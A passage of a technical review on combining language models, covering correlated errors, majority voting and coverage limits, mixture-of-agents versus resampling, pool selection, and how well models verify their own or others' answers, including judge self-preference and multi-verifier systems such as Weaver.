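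The correlation of errors, rho, partly explains this. It is 1 if two models always fail on the same problems and 0 if their failures are unrelated. Across five benchmarks, rho averaged 0.68 between samples of one model, 0.52 between Qwen models of different sizes, and 0.47 between models from different companies. Using models from different companies lowered rho from 0.76 to 0.41 on AIME 2024, but only from 0.67 to 0.56 on AIME 2025.

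### When every model gives the same wrong answer

A vote gives no warning when all the models agree on one wrong answer. Liu derives a formula for how often this happens with M models:

P(all agree on one wrong answer) = s^M × ∏ ((1 − a)k + j) / (k + j), for j from 0 to M − 1, where k = 1/rho − 1

Here a is the models' average accuracy, and s is the shared-error rate, the chance that a model which is wrong gives the particular wrong answer that the others tend to give. The derivation assumes that each problem has its own difficulty, which sets the chance that any model solves it, and that the models succeed or fail independently given that difficulty. A higher rho means that difficulty varies more between problems. The product is the chance that all M models are wrong, and s^M is the chance that they all give the same answer if they are.

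With an accuracy of 0.7, a rho of 0.2, a shared-error rate of 0.5 and three models, k is 4 and (1 − a)k is 1.2:

- all three wrong: (1.2/4) × (2.2/5) × (3.2/6) = 0.070
- all on the same answer: 0.5³ = 0.125
- both: 0.070 × 0.125 = 0.009, or about 0.9%.

If the errors were independent, the first figure would be 0.3³ = 0.027 and the result would be about 0.3%. A fairly weak correlation nearly triples the risk, which matters for any system that treats agreement as a reason to answer.

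The measured rate for the four models was 0.4% on MATH-500, 3.0% on GPQA and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro. The formula needs an adjustment for MMLU-Pro, where several wrong options can each attract models. It predicts 41% if it assumes one such option and 15.5% if it assumes several.

The GPQA figure comes from six questions, which Liu read one by one. In two, the models were right but the grader failed to match the form of their answer. In another, all four models gave an enthalpy of 1,900 kJ per mole where the answer key has 11.44 kJ per gram, the same quantity in a different unit. The models seem to have learned the same textbook convention, and adding a fifth model that follows it wouldn't help.

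### How alike are the mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this on a much larger scale, using published answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford, two models that both got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 12.7% by chance.

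Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more mistakes. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when they came from different companies. One possible reason is that some of a strong model's few remaining errors are on questions with a wrong answer key, where good models would agree on the right answer. In one case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

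Shared mistakes can make a vote worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions (the coverage), but a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Hidden Clones* (2026) describes a similar problem with questions about images. Five of its 17 models belonged to one family, and their shared errors helped outvote the best model when it was right. Overall, voting beat that model by only 0.4 points, while coverage was almost 9 points higher.

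A large pool of numerical estimates can be less informative than two independent ones, even when the estimates come from different models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studies Fermi estimates, which are rough guesses at unknown quantities. The errors of two different models had a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.91 for two attempts by one model. The average of N estimates with correlation r is as informative as the average of N / (1 + (N − 1)r) independent ones. Thirty estimates from different models are therefore equivalent to about 1.65 independent estimates, and thirty from one model to about 1.1. Even an unlimited number of different models would be equivalent to only 1.7. Mistakes in the answer key weren't the main cause of the shared error, since removing the suspect items changed its average by only about 5%.

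### A ceiling that pairwise correlation can't reveal

Chen (2026) argues in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that people deciding whether to combine models should look at beta, the co-failure rate, instead of the usual measure, rho averaged over pairs of models. Beta is the share of problems on which every model is wrong, so no rule that returns one of the models' answers can be right more often than 1 − beta. This is the same coverage limit, applied to a pool with one candidate from each model.

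| Questions | Models | Best model alone | Ceiling (1 − beta) | All models wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 83.6% | 94.8% | 17 of 330 |
| Programming contests | 18 | 82.5% | 92.1% | 5 of 63 |
| GPQA, multiple choice | 52 | 84.6% | 100% | 0 of 130 |

On MATH-500, beta was 5.2% (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%), about 2.5 times the 2.1% predicted by a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations. The prediction was necessarily right for pools of two models, but it fell further short as Chen added more. All the models seem to fail together on some problems, which pairwise correlations don't capture well.

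The GPQA ceiling of 100% depends heavily on the answer format. Chen removed the options from 79 of the questions and had five language models grade the free-response answers. All the models failed on 10 of the 79, a beta of 12.7%, whereas at least one model had answered each question correctly when the options were given. Lucky guesses must explain part of the difference. If ten models guess independently among four options, at least one is right 94% of the time. Such guesses count towards coverage, but they don't come with good reasoning that a selector could find.

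A small example shows why no calculation from pairs can recover beta. Suppose there are four kinds of question, each making up a quarter of the total, and two pools of three models:

| Kind of question | Wrong in pool A | Wrong in pool B |
|---|---|---|
| First | no model | all three models |
| Second | models 1 and 2 | model 1 only |
| Third | models 1 and 3 | model 2 only |
| Fourth | models 2 and 3 | model 3 only |

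In both pools, each model is wrong on half the questions and any two models are wrong together on a quarter of them, so every pairwise correlation between their errors is zero. But the three models are never all wrong together in pool A, while in pool B they are all wrong on a quarter of the questions.

Beta is also an incomplete measure. If these are true-or-false questions, a majority vote is right on only 25% of them in pool A and on 75% in pool B. Pool A has the higher maximum accuracy, but reaching it requires a selector that can pick out the one correct model when the others are wrong.

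The scores behind some of these measurements look too low. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (Tomihari and Ichikawa, 2026) reports that Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, solved 98.6% of MATH-500 at the first attempt. It missed only seven of the 500 problems, so it must have solved at least ten of the 17 on which all of Chen's models failed. Differences in grading or in how much the models could write probably explain part of the 5.2%. Liu's MMLU-Pro results have a similar problem. The four-model vote scored 45.8%, although one of the four, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 85.0% by itself on Chen's sample of the same benchmark. A grader that rejects right answers inflates both beta and the rate of unanimous errors. The size of the effect therefore depends on the accuracy of these figures, though the mathematical argument does not.

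A system may capture little of the possible gain, even when that gain is large. Chen tested four routers, which pick a model for each question before any model has answered. The routers chose among 15 models on a mixture of fairly easy benchmarks, where perfect routing would have scored 4.4 points higher than the best single model. The best router captured 9% of that gain, with an interval that easily includes zero. Two others did worse than always using the best model, and the fourth, GPT-5-mini with a description of each model's strengths, sent every question to the same model. However, routers see only the question, so these results are weak evidence about verifiers that read the candidate answers.

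### Mixing models or resampling the best one

A system with money for six attempts can ask six models once each or ask the best model six times. The dispute over which is better began with systems that merge answers. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024), several open models answered a question and other models combined their answers over two or three rounds. The combined answers scored higher than GPT-4o's on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares answers with GPT-4's reference answers.

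Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, repeated the two-round version with six models, then replaced the six answers with six attempts by the strongest model. The mixture won 59.1% of comparisons and the resampled model 65.7%. The six models' individual win rates ranged from 25.4% to 53.1%, so the mixture included some much weaker answers. In over 200 further experiments, the quality and diversity of the answers both helped, but quality mattered more.

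The comparison depends on knowing which model is best. Li and colleagues also tested three models that specialize in mathematics, code and general knowledge. On each subject, resampling the matching specialist beat all 13 mixtures. When they combined the subjects into a single test, two mixtures came out ahead, but by less than half a point.

Chen found that the answer for voting depends on whether the models are about equally good. These results sit alongside the earlier ones as follows:

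| Source and task | Mixed pool | Compared with | Gain from mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, MMLU-Pro | every set of three from 15 models | best of the three, alone | −10 points on average |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | 15 models | best model, alone | −6.2 points |
| Li and colleagues, AlpacaEval (merging) | six unequal models | best model, six attempts | −6.6 points |
| Chen, MMLU-Pro | three models of similar accuracy | best model, three attempts | +2.7 points on average |
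| Liu, AIME 2024 | two to four models | one model resampled, averaged over four | +12.5 to +16.7 points |

Much of the disagreement comes from the different baselines in the third column. Liu's large gain is measured against the average of four models, some of which were much weaker at AIME than others, while the losses are all measured against the best model. Chen's comparison is the fairest because it uses models of matched quality. Its gain was small, but it was positive in all 60 splits of the data. On MATH-500, where the models' errors were more alike, the gain was 2.0 points and not significant.

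The type of answer also matters. Open-ended mathematics problems have many possible wrong answers, so mistakes tend to scatter and the correct answer can win a vote even if only a minority of models give it. Multiple-choice questions limit wrong models to the same few options, which makes it likely that some model is right but also that a wrong answer wins the vote.

The choice of baseline can even change the result within one experiment. Kim (2026), in *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?*, gave a merging model answers from two different models on MultiHopRAG, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents. Its accuracy was 9.3 points higher than when it saw one answer twice, but only 1.0 point higher than when it saw that answer once, and 3.0 points lower than when it answered the question by itself. The last two differences could easily be noise. Repeating the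 answer apparently lowered the merging model's accuracy, which made the second model look more useful than it was.

Results improved with better candidates. On FRAMES, another set of questions that need several facts, answers from three weaker models lowered the merging model's accuracy from 46.5% to 41.5%. Answers from three stronger models, which also had far more room to reason, raised it to 62.0%. Just one of the stronger answers raised it to 55.3%, so more than half of the improvement came from having a good answer to read.

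### Choosing models for a pool

If models made independent errors, choosing them would be easy. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove that for true-or-false questions the best pool of k models would then consist of the k most accurate. With correlated errors, the most accurate models may add little to one another, and extra models can't push the error rate below a floor. For equally accurate models with the same correlation between every pair, the floor is

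Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − accuracy) / √rho)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and rho is the correlation between the underlying tendencies to fail, not between the failures themselves. Models that are each 80% accurate, with a rho of 0.5, will be wrong at least 11.7% of the time however many of them vote.

Their method adds one model at a time, choosing the one that adds the most information about the right answer to what the pool already provides. On medical questions it picked GPT-5-chat, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are all fairly strong and come from four companies. This pool had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models, four of which came from OpenAI. GPT-5-chat alone had an error rate of about 16.9%, so the method's pool improved on it by roughly half a point, while the five most accurate models gave no improvement. A rule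 that put too much weight on avoiding similar answers did badly because it added Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-nano, two of the weakest models available.

Turkmen and colleagues also found that pairwise correlations predicted quite well how often many of their 12 models failed together. This seems to contradict Chen, but pool size may explain the difference, since Chen's shortfall was largest with all 67 models.

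When a model merges the answers, the best pool also depends on the merging model. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble*, started with 40 model-prompt combinations and tried several rules for choosing five. In the table, CLadder is a set of yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, and the AIME questions are in a multiple-choice format.

| Rule | AIME | CLadder | MMLU-Pro |
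|---|---|---|---|
| The five most accurate | 37.7% | 77.7% | 74.6% |
| The most accurate, then the most different | 48.3% | 74.2% | 68.3% |
| Whichever model most improves the merged answer | 65.4% | 81.2% | 73.8% |
| No choice, all 40 | 65.8% | 80.1% | 72.4% |

The third rule was the most dependable, but it needed 400 questions with known answers and 16,000 calls to the merging model. Using all 40 worked nearly as well and needed no search, but it takes much more computation for every later question.

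Choosing models for diversity helps less with plain voting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares five-model pools that answer the same number of questions. By majority vote, pools chosen for diversity gave 14.4 wrong answers per 100 questions and the comparison pools gave 15.4. When four of the five models had to agree, the rates were not clearly different, at 5.0 and 5.1.

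### Raising the ceiling with new candidates

The 1 − beta ceiling applies only to systems that return one of the original answers. A verifier often notices what is wrong with a candidate, and ordinary selection throws this information away after ranking. Tomihari and Ichikawa use it to write new candidates. Their method works as follows:

1. The verifier checks each candidate against a list of requirements, marking each one as satisfied, violated or unknown, and picks a winner.
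2. If every candidate scores badly, or too many requirements remain unknown, the model writes three more candidates. It repairs the winner, repairs the runner-up, and solves the problem again with a new approach.
3. The system discards duplicates and invalid answers. New programs must also compile and pass the public tests.
4. The verifier chooses again between the original winner and the surviving new candidates.

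Each experiment used only one model, so these results concern the limit set by a fixed pool of candidates, not the effect of mixing models. All five of Gemma 4 31B's original candidates were wrong on 117 of the 1,055 programming problems in LiveCodeBench, and the method solved 18 of those. With Qwen3-32B, a weaker model, it solved 7 of 215 such problems.

The method also failed on some problems that a perfect selector would have solved. Gemma recovered 18 problems but missed 18 others whose original pool contained a right answer, so its final accuracy of 88.9% equalled the original coverage. This was 1.3 points higher than Gemma scored with the pivot tournament from *LLM-as-a-Verifier* on the original pool. All of that gain came from the recovered problems, since the new method solved four fewer problems than the tournament on pools that mixed right and wrong candidates.

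Across two models and eight benchmarks, the method did better than selection from the fixed pool in nine of 16 cases, tied in four and did worse in three. Tomihari and Ichikawa ran each experiment only once, and many of the differences are under a point. They also didn't compare the repairs with three fresh attempts written without the verifier's comments. Fresh attempts raise coverage too, so it's unclear how many of the 18 problems the comments helped solve.

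## Should a model check its own answers or those of another?

The easiest verifier to set up is the model that wrote the candidate answers, because it is already running. However, whatever led the model to a wrong answer may also make that answer look right when the model checks it. A different model might not make the same mistake, but it is usually also stronger or weaker, and many experiments on self-checking change the model and its strength at the same time.

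Other experiments mix checking with solving. Liu found that DeepSeek-V3.2 chose a right answer on 70.0% of OlympiadBench problems when it judged its own candidates, compared with 76.9% for a panel of other models. But the panel, as before, solved the problems itself instead of checking the candidates.

### How much a verifier adds

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 open models judge their own and other models' solutions to problems from nine benchmarks, which ranged from Sudoku and school mathematics to factual questions. For each judgment, the verifier saw a problem and one solution, reasoned about the solution, and labelled it correct or incorrect.

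A verifier's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of right candidates it accepts, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong ones it accepts. Lu and colleagues combine these with the generator's accuracy, p, to get the verifier gain:

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

verifier gain = precision − p

Precision is the share of accepted candidates that are correct, so the gain is how much more often an accepted candidate is correct than a random one. Suppose a generator is correct 60% of the time and a verifier has a TPR of 0.9. Out of 100 candidates, the verifier accepts 54 of the 60 correct ones. With an FPR of 0.4, it also accepts 16 of the 40 wrong ones, so 54 of the 70 accepted candidates (77%) are correct, a gain of 17 points. With an FPR of 0.8, it accepts 32 wrong ones, so precision drops to 63% and the gain to 3 points.

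A verifier can have high accuracy without improving the results. If a generator is right 95% of the time, a verifier that accepts every answer has an accuracy of 95% and a gain of zero.

The gain is meant to predict how much a system improves when it keeps drawing candidates until the verifier accepts one. Lu and colleagues ran this procedure with 144 pairs of models, and the predictions tracked the real improvements more closely with a limit of ten draws than with three. However, the formula treats all problems as equally hard, and drawing again doesn't help on problems that the generator never solves. The gain is therefore safer for comparing verifiers than for forecasting a system's accuracy.

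Verification helped most when a model checked answers from other families, less when it checked those of other models in its own family, and least when it checked its own. (A family is a series such as Qwen3, with models of several sizes.) Being better at solving problems didn't make a model better at improving its own answers. More accurate models accepted more wrong solutions from themselves and from other models in their family, but slightly fewer from other families.

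Lu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is similarity, since the verifier accepted more wrong solutions when the two models' solutions were more alike. The second is that newer models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The model probably can't detect the errors that remain after this checking, so a further check finds little. Counting phrases is a crude measure, though, since a model can write "wait" without catching an error.

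The larger gains from checking other families may also reflect weaker generators. When a strong model checks itself, the generator is accurate and leaves few errors to catch. Many generators in other families are weaker, so there is more to gain and the errors are probably easier to spot. Comparing cross-family with same-family checking is fairer, because families contain weak models too. But Qwen3 and DeepSeek were especially strong families, so the models they checked in other families tended to be weaker than those in their own.

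The family labels are also loose. Lu and colleagues count a model before and after its final training as two different families, and their DeepSeek models are Qwen models trained on DeepSeek's output. All the models were open and had at most 72 billion parameters, so it's unclear how far the results apply to the best current models.

Gains were also larger in mathematics and logic puzzles than on factual questions. Checking a completed Sudoku grid is much easier than filling one in, whereas checking a fact mostly requires knowing it.

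### When a verdict should overturn the vote

In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) varied only the verifier. Models with 4 to 12 billion parameters wrote four candidate solutions per problem. If the answers differed, a verifier read one solution for each distinct answer, without seeing the vote counts. The verifier was either the model that wrote the candidates or gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open reasoning model from OpenAI.

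For each candidate, the verifier was prompted to fill in a form that named the candidate's strategy, quoted the facts the strategy relied on, checked the strategy's conditions, and called the candidate sound or flawed. The system returned a candidate that the verifier called sound, using votes to choose if there were several, and kept the majority answer if there were none. The table also includes a version in which gpt-oss-120b reasoned freely and named its choice. JEEBench consists of questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam.

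| Selector, four candidates | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 88.5% | 56.4% | 24.0% |
| Generator checks itself, with the form | 85.1% | 54.1% | 21.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b, with the form | 93.5% | 62.3% | 27.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, reasoning freely | 94.1% | 66.0% | 36.7% |
| Coverage | 94.5% | 68.8% | 41.8% |

With the form, the stronger verifier gained 5.0, 5.9 and 3.5 points over the vote. When the generators checked their own answers, they lost 3.3, 2.3 and 2.2 points, although the JEEBench loss could be noise. On GSM8K, self-checking corrected 18 wrong answers but made 57 right ones wrong, while gpt-oss-120b corrected 61 and made two wrong.

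About half of these problems were altered versions of benchmark questions, and gpt-oss-120b had helped screen the alterations, which could have favoured it. But it also beat the vote on the unaltered questions, by 3.8, 6.7 and 2.8 points.

Agrawal and colleagues explain the difference with a rule for when a verdict should overturn a vote. An answer with three of the four votes starts out more likely to be right than an answer with one, and the evidence from the verdict has to outweigh that advantage:

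TPR / FPR > odds that the majority answer is right / odds that the challenger is right

The odds are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. The left side is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the verifier is to call a right candidate sound than a wrong one. On GSM8K problems that the researchers set aside for this purpose, answers with three votes were right 77.8% of the time (odds of 3.5), and answers with one vote were right 9.7% of the time (odds of about 0.11). A verdict must therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 32 to overturn a three-to-one vote, about 10 if the leading answer has only two votes, and anything above 1 to break a tie.

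When checking their own candidate answers, the generators called 57.0% of the right ones and 36.5% of the wrong ones sound, a ratio of 1.6. For gpt-oss-120b, the rates were 86.7% and 1.8%, a ratio of about 48. The self-check verdicts contained too little information to overturn anything except a tie, whatever the decision rule.

The precision formula from Lu and colleagues is the same calculation. In the earlier example, a candidate starts with odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, gives odds of about 3.4, which is a probability of 77%.

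The rule is only approximate. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-120b had a likelihood ratio of 11.8, well below the 27.9 needed there to overturn a three-to-one vote. The system still overturned five such votes, correcting a wrong answer each time. It did so only when the verifier also did not rate the majority answer as sound, which is evidence the simple ratio leaves out.

Some transcripts suggest how self-checking goes wrong. In one problem, Sara gets paid for mowing the lawn only after the first four times. The model quoted this condition correctly, then approved a solution that counted pay for every mowing. It misread the condition, apparently as it had when solving the problem.

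The form itself turned out to be a handicap. Reasoning freely, gpt-oss-120b did better by 0.6, 3.7 and 9.2 points, and used less text. With the form, it became reluctant to approve anything on harder problems, and the share of right candidates it called sound fell from 86.7% on GSM8K to 25.0% on JEEBench. (The form does produce labels for what went wrong, which could help someone inspecting the system.)

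Agrawal and colleagues didn't test the generators as verifiers with the same free-form prompt. When they asked the generators to pick the candidate most consistent with the others, accuracy changed by +0.9, +0.4 and −1.9 points, and none of these changes was statistically significant. So the harm from self-checking may depend on the prompt, but neither prompt showed a clear benefit.

### Is the verifier selecting or just solving?

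A model as strong as gpt-oss-120b might have done just as well by answering the questions itself. Agrawal and colleagues didn't measure this, but *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) makes this comparison on questions about long videos. Its measure, the Selection Increment, is a verifier's accuracy when it chooses among candidate answers minus its accuracy on the same questions with the candidates hidden.

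Qwen3.5-27B generated eight candidate answers for each of 1,837 questions in the Video-Holmes benchmark. The majority vote scored 58.9%, and coverage was 78.8%. Each verifier then took the video as input and picked an answer. Muse Spark 1.1, the last verifier in the table, is a model from Meta.

| Verifier | Candidates hidden | Choosing among candidates | Selection Increment | Compared with the vote |
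|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 32.5% | 51.8% | +19.3 | −7.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 39.7% | 57.3% | +17.6 | −1.6 |
| InternVL3-38B | 47.7% | 58.6% | +10.9 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1% | 62.0% | +7.9 | +3.1 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 59.4% | 61.9% | +2.5 | +2.8 |

Phi gained 19.3 points from seeing the candidates but still finished 7.1 points below the vote. Its gain is large mostly because it does so badly alone. A verifier that ignored the video and copied the most common answer would score 58.9%, which for Phi would be a gain of 26.4 points.

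The increment is more useful for judging a strong verifier. On TempCompass, another video benchmark, Muse beat the vote by 7.9 points, but it scored 87.2% with the candidates and 88.3% without them, so asking Muse alone would have worked better. On VRBench, where the vote was already right 91% of the time, both Muse and GPT-5.6 Sol made the results worse. A few hundred labelled questions are enough to find out which case applies, by measuring the accuracy of the vote, the verifier alone, and the verifier with candidates.

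A verifier that is shown candidate answers can still solve the question itself and return an answer that no candidate gave. If only answers from the pool are counted, GPT-5.6 Sol's lead on Video-Holmes falls from 3.1 to 1.8 points and is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The best selection result on this benchmark is therefore uncertain.

The order of the answers also influenced weak verifiers' choices. On EgoSchema, which has five options per question, Phi chose option A up to 8 percentage points more often than it was correct, and the last option 10 points less often. None of the stronger verifiers chose A more than 1.4 points too often. Phi's bias toward the first option was significant only when it replied with just a letter instead of the requested format.

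Larger models can have a similar problem when they compare two texts. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested judges from four open model families on pairs of answers, showing each pair in both orders. Swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs, and in 78.8% for the Gemma 2 judge. Tossing a coin would change the winner in only half the pairs, so the judges were partly choosing by position. Running both orders, as Guan and Du do in their tournaments, cancels the advantage of position, but when the two verdicts conflict, they don't show which answer is better.

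### Do judges favour models like themselves?

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges favour models similar to themselves, whether or not they come from the same company. Nine judges marked answers from 39 models to MMLU-Pro questions, without options or an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the small Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama was more accurate, scoring 51% against Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

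Measuring similarity takes some care, because two accurate models agree often even if they have nothing in common. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. A basic measure corrects for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models actually match on 91% of questions, their similarity is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues extend the measure to account for which wrong answers the models give and how confident they are. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. The remaining correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and were generally weaker for larger judges.

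Awuni and colleagues isolate the effect of model family by keeping the candidates fixed and changing the judge. The judges compared answers to everyday requests, and none judged its own writing. Answers from the Qwen family won 62.0% of the time with the Qwen judge (counting ties as half a win) and 54.4% with the other judges, a difference of 7.6 points. All four families did better with a judge from their own family, by between 3.4 points (Llama) and 8.4 points (Gemma).

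Measuring bias by how much a judge favours its own family's answers over other families' would have been misleading, because the gap also depends on the quality of the answers. The Qwen judge favoured Qwen's answers by 16 points, but Qwen's answers were also the best. The Yi judge shows no bias by this measure, because the 7.6-point lift it gave Yi's answers was offset by their low quality.

Part of the family effect seems to come from familiarity. Each word in answers from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to the judge as each word in answers from other families. When Awuni and colleagues controlled for predictability, the family effect shrank by 61%, although this doesn't prove that predictability causes it. Among other models, *Play Favorites* (2025) finds that, after controlling for quality, GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to their own families, but Llama and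 Mistral judges didn't.

A judge can also approve its own wrong answer just because it can't do the problem. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) took cases where a judge had answered badly and measured how strongly it preferred its own answer to a better one. They then replaced the judge's answer with an equally bad one from another model. On average, about 90% of the apparent self-preference remained.

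The other 10% wasn't evenly spread across models. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 19 points more support than other models' wrong answers, and Llama-3.3-70B gave its own 23 points more. Some smaller models showed no self-preference. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) recommends having judges reason before giving a verdict, but when Roytburg and colleagues tried this with their control, the results were inconsistent and some Qwen models became more biased.

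If models favor their own answers mostly because they can't judge the problem, a different model that can't judge it either will make many of the same mistakes. In that case, a verifier's ability to judge the problem matters more than whether it wrote the answer.

### Separating strength from difference

Lu and colleagues vary model strength and family together. Agrawal and colleagues show that changing the verifier can turn a loss into a gain, but their two kinds of verifier differ in family, size and reasoning training, and they acknowledge that they can't tell which matters. Goel and colleagues and Awuni and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of differences between models, but they measure how judges score answers, not whether the selected answers are right.

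The Video-Holmes comparison is the best evidence on verifier strength, because every verifier in that table chose from the same pool and none came from the Qwen family. InternVL3-38B did about 1.3 points better than InternVL3-8B, a smaller model from the same family.

*Selecting or Solving?* also has two models check both their own candidates and each other's. The table shows the gain over the vote on Video-Holmes:

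| Candidates from | Qwen3.5-27B chooses | Muse Spark 1.1 chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | +0.05 points | +2.8 points |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 0.00 points | +0.8 points |

Qwen gained nothing from checking Muse's candidates, so being a different model is not enough to make a checker useful. Muse gained more from checking Qwen's candidates than its own, which would fit with difference also helping. But the gap is only 2 points, and the two sets of candidates differ in more than which model wrote them, because Muse used half as many video frames as Qwen to write its candidates.

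On TempCompass, Qwen's self-check picked the most common answer 95.1% of the time, so it may simply have been repeating the vote. This is safer than the self-checks that turned right answers into wrong ones on GSM8K, but it requires an extra pass through the video to get a result that the vote already provides.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared how well a model finds errors in its own work with how well other models find them. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean, each with five planted errors. Song then gave the same review prompt to Claude in a new session and to three other models. Claude's F1 score was 28.6%. GPT-5.4 scored 32.1%, which wasn't significantly different, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lighter model, scored 27.0%.

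The results differed by type of work, which the averages don't show. Claude did better than GPT-5.4 on code (40.7% against 29.8%) but worse on tutorials (24.5% against 40.7%). The experiment was small, and Song didn't test these differences for significance. The scoring may also have been unfair to Claude, because software matched the reviews to Korean descriptions of the errors partly by keyword, and many of Claude's reviews were in English.

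Some models can judge their own answers much better than chance. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) measures how well models' judgments of their own answers separate right from wrong on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, using a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters scored about 0.77, and one with 7 billion scored about 0.89. A DeepSeek model about the size of the larger Qwen scored much lower, so size alone doesn't make a model good at judging its own answers.

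*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models judged their own solutions much more accurately after training on that task. They also became good at judging another model's solutions, which suggests that they learned something about checking solutions in general.

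## Do several verifiers together do better than one?

Combining several verifiers' verdicts can compensate for one verifier's mistakes. Coverage still limits the panel's accuracy, and how close the panel gets to that limit depends on how good the verifiers are and whether they all accept the same wrong candidates.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, present Weaver, a system that combines 33 open reward models and language-model judges with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen, in *Weaver*, describe the problem it addresses using GPQA Diamond, a particularly difficult set of GPQA questions. With 100 candidates per question from Llama 3.3 70B, coverage was 82.8% but the majority vote scored only 45.5%, compared with 42.9% for a single attempt. (As in Chen's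 GPQA results, some of the coverage is probably luck.)

No single verifier could close this gap, since each judged only 43% to 62% of samples correctly. But when at least 20 verifiers agreed, their shared verdict was right 91% of the time, compared with 48% when they were evenly split. Weaver uses these patterns of agreement as follows:

1. It rescales each verifier's scores to run from 0 to 1, because some verifiers output probabilities and others output arbitrary numbers.
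2. It converts each score to "accept" or "reject", using thresholds tuned on a few labelled questions (about 1% of the benchmark). The same questions give an estimate of p, the share of candidates that are correct.
3. It drops verifiers that accept too many or too few candidates. If between 20% and 80% of candidates are correct, for example, it drops any verifier whose acceptance rate is outside that range.
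4. It estimates the true and false positive rates of the remaining verifiers from how often they agree.
5. It combines the verdicts into a probability that each candidate is correct, and returns the candidate with the highest probability.

The fourth step needs no labels beyond the estimate of p. It assumes that verifiers err independently, so that once we know whether a candidate is right, one verifier's verdict tells us nothing more about another's. For verifiers A and B, this gives

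P(both accept) = p × TPR_A × TPR_B + (1 − p) × FPR_A × FPR_B

Suppose half the candidates are right, and verifiers A, B and C each accept half of them. If the verdicts were unrelated, any two verifiers would both accept 25% of candidates. Suppose that A and B actually both accept 37%, A and C 33%, and B and C 31%, which is 12, 8 and 6 points more than chance. Write d for a verifier's TPR minus its FPR. The formula implies that the excess for A and B is p(1 − p) × d_A × d_B, and likewise for the other pairs, so

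d_A² = (0.12 × 0.08) / (0.25 × 0.06) = 0.64

This gives d_A = 0.8, and then d_B = 0.6 and d_C = 0.4. Since each verifier accepts half the candidates, A must have a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, B must have 0.8 and 0.2, and C must have 0.7 and 0.3. A negative d_A would fit equally well, so the method must also assume that most verifiers are better than chance. With dozens of verifiers, there are more equations than unknowns, and Weaver looks for the rates that fit them best.

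The rates determine how much weight each verifier's verdict gets. If A accepts a candidate that B and C reject, the odds that it is right are 0.9/0.1 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.3/0.7, or about 0.96, a probability of 49%. A plain vote would reject this candidate two to one, but A is accurate enough to almost cancel out the other two.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues compared Weaver with other ways of selecting from the same 100 candidates. The average in the last column also includes college-level questions from MMLU.

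| Selector | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 83.0% | 47.4% | 74.4% | 72.2% |
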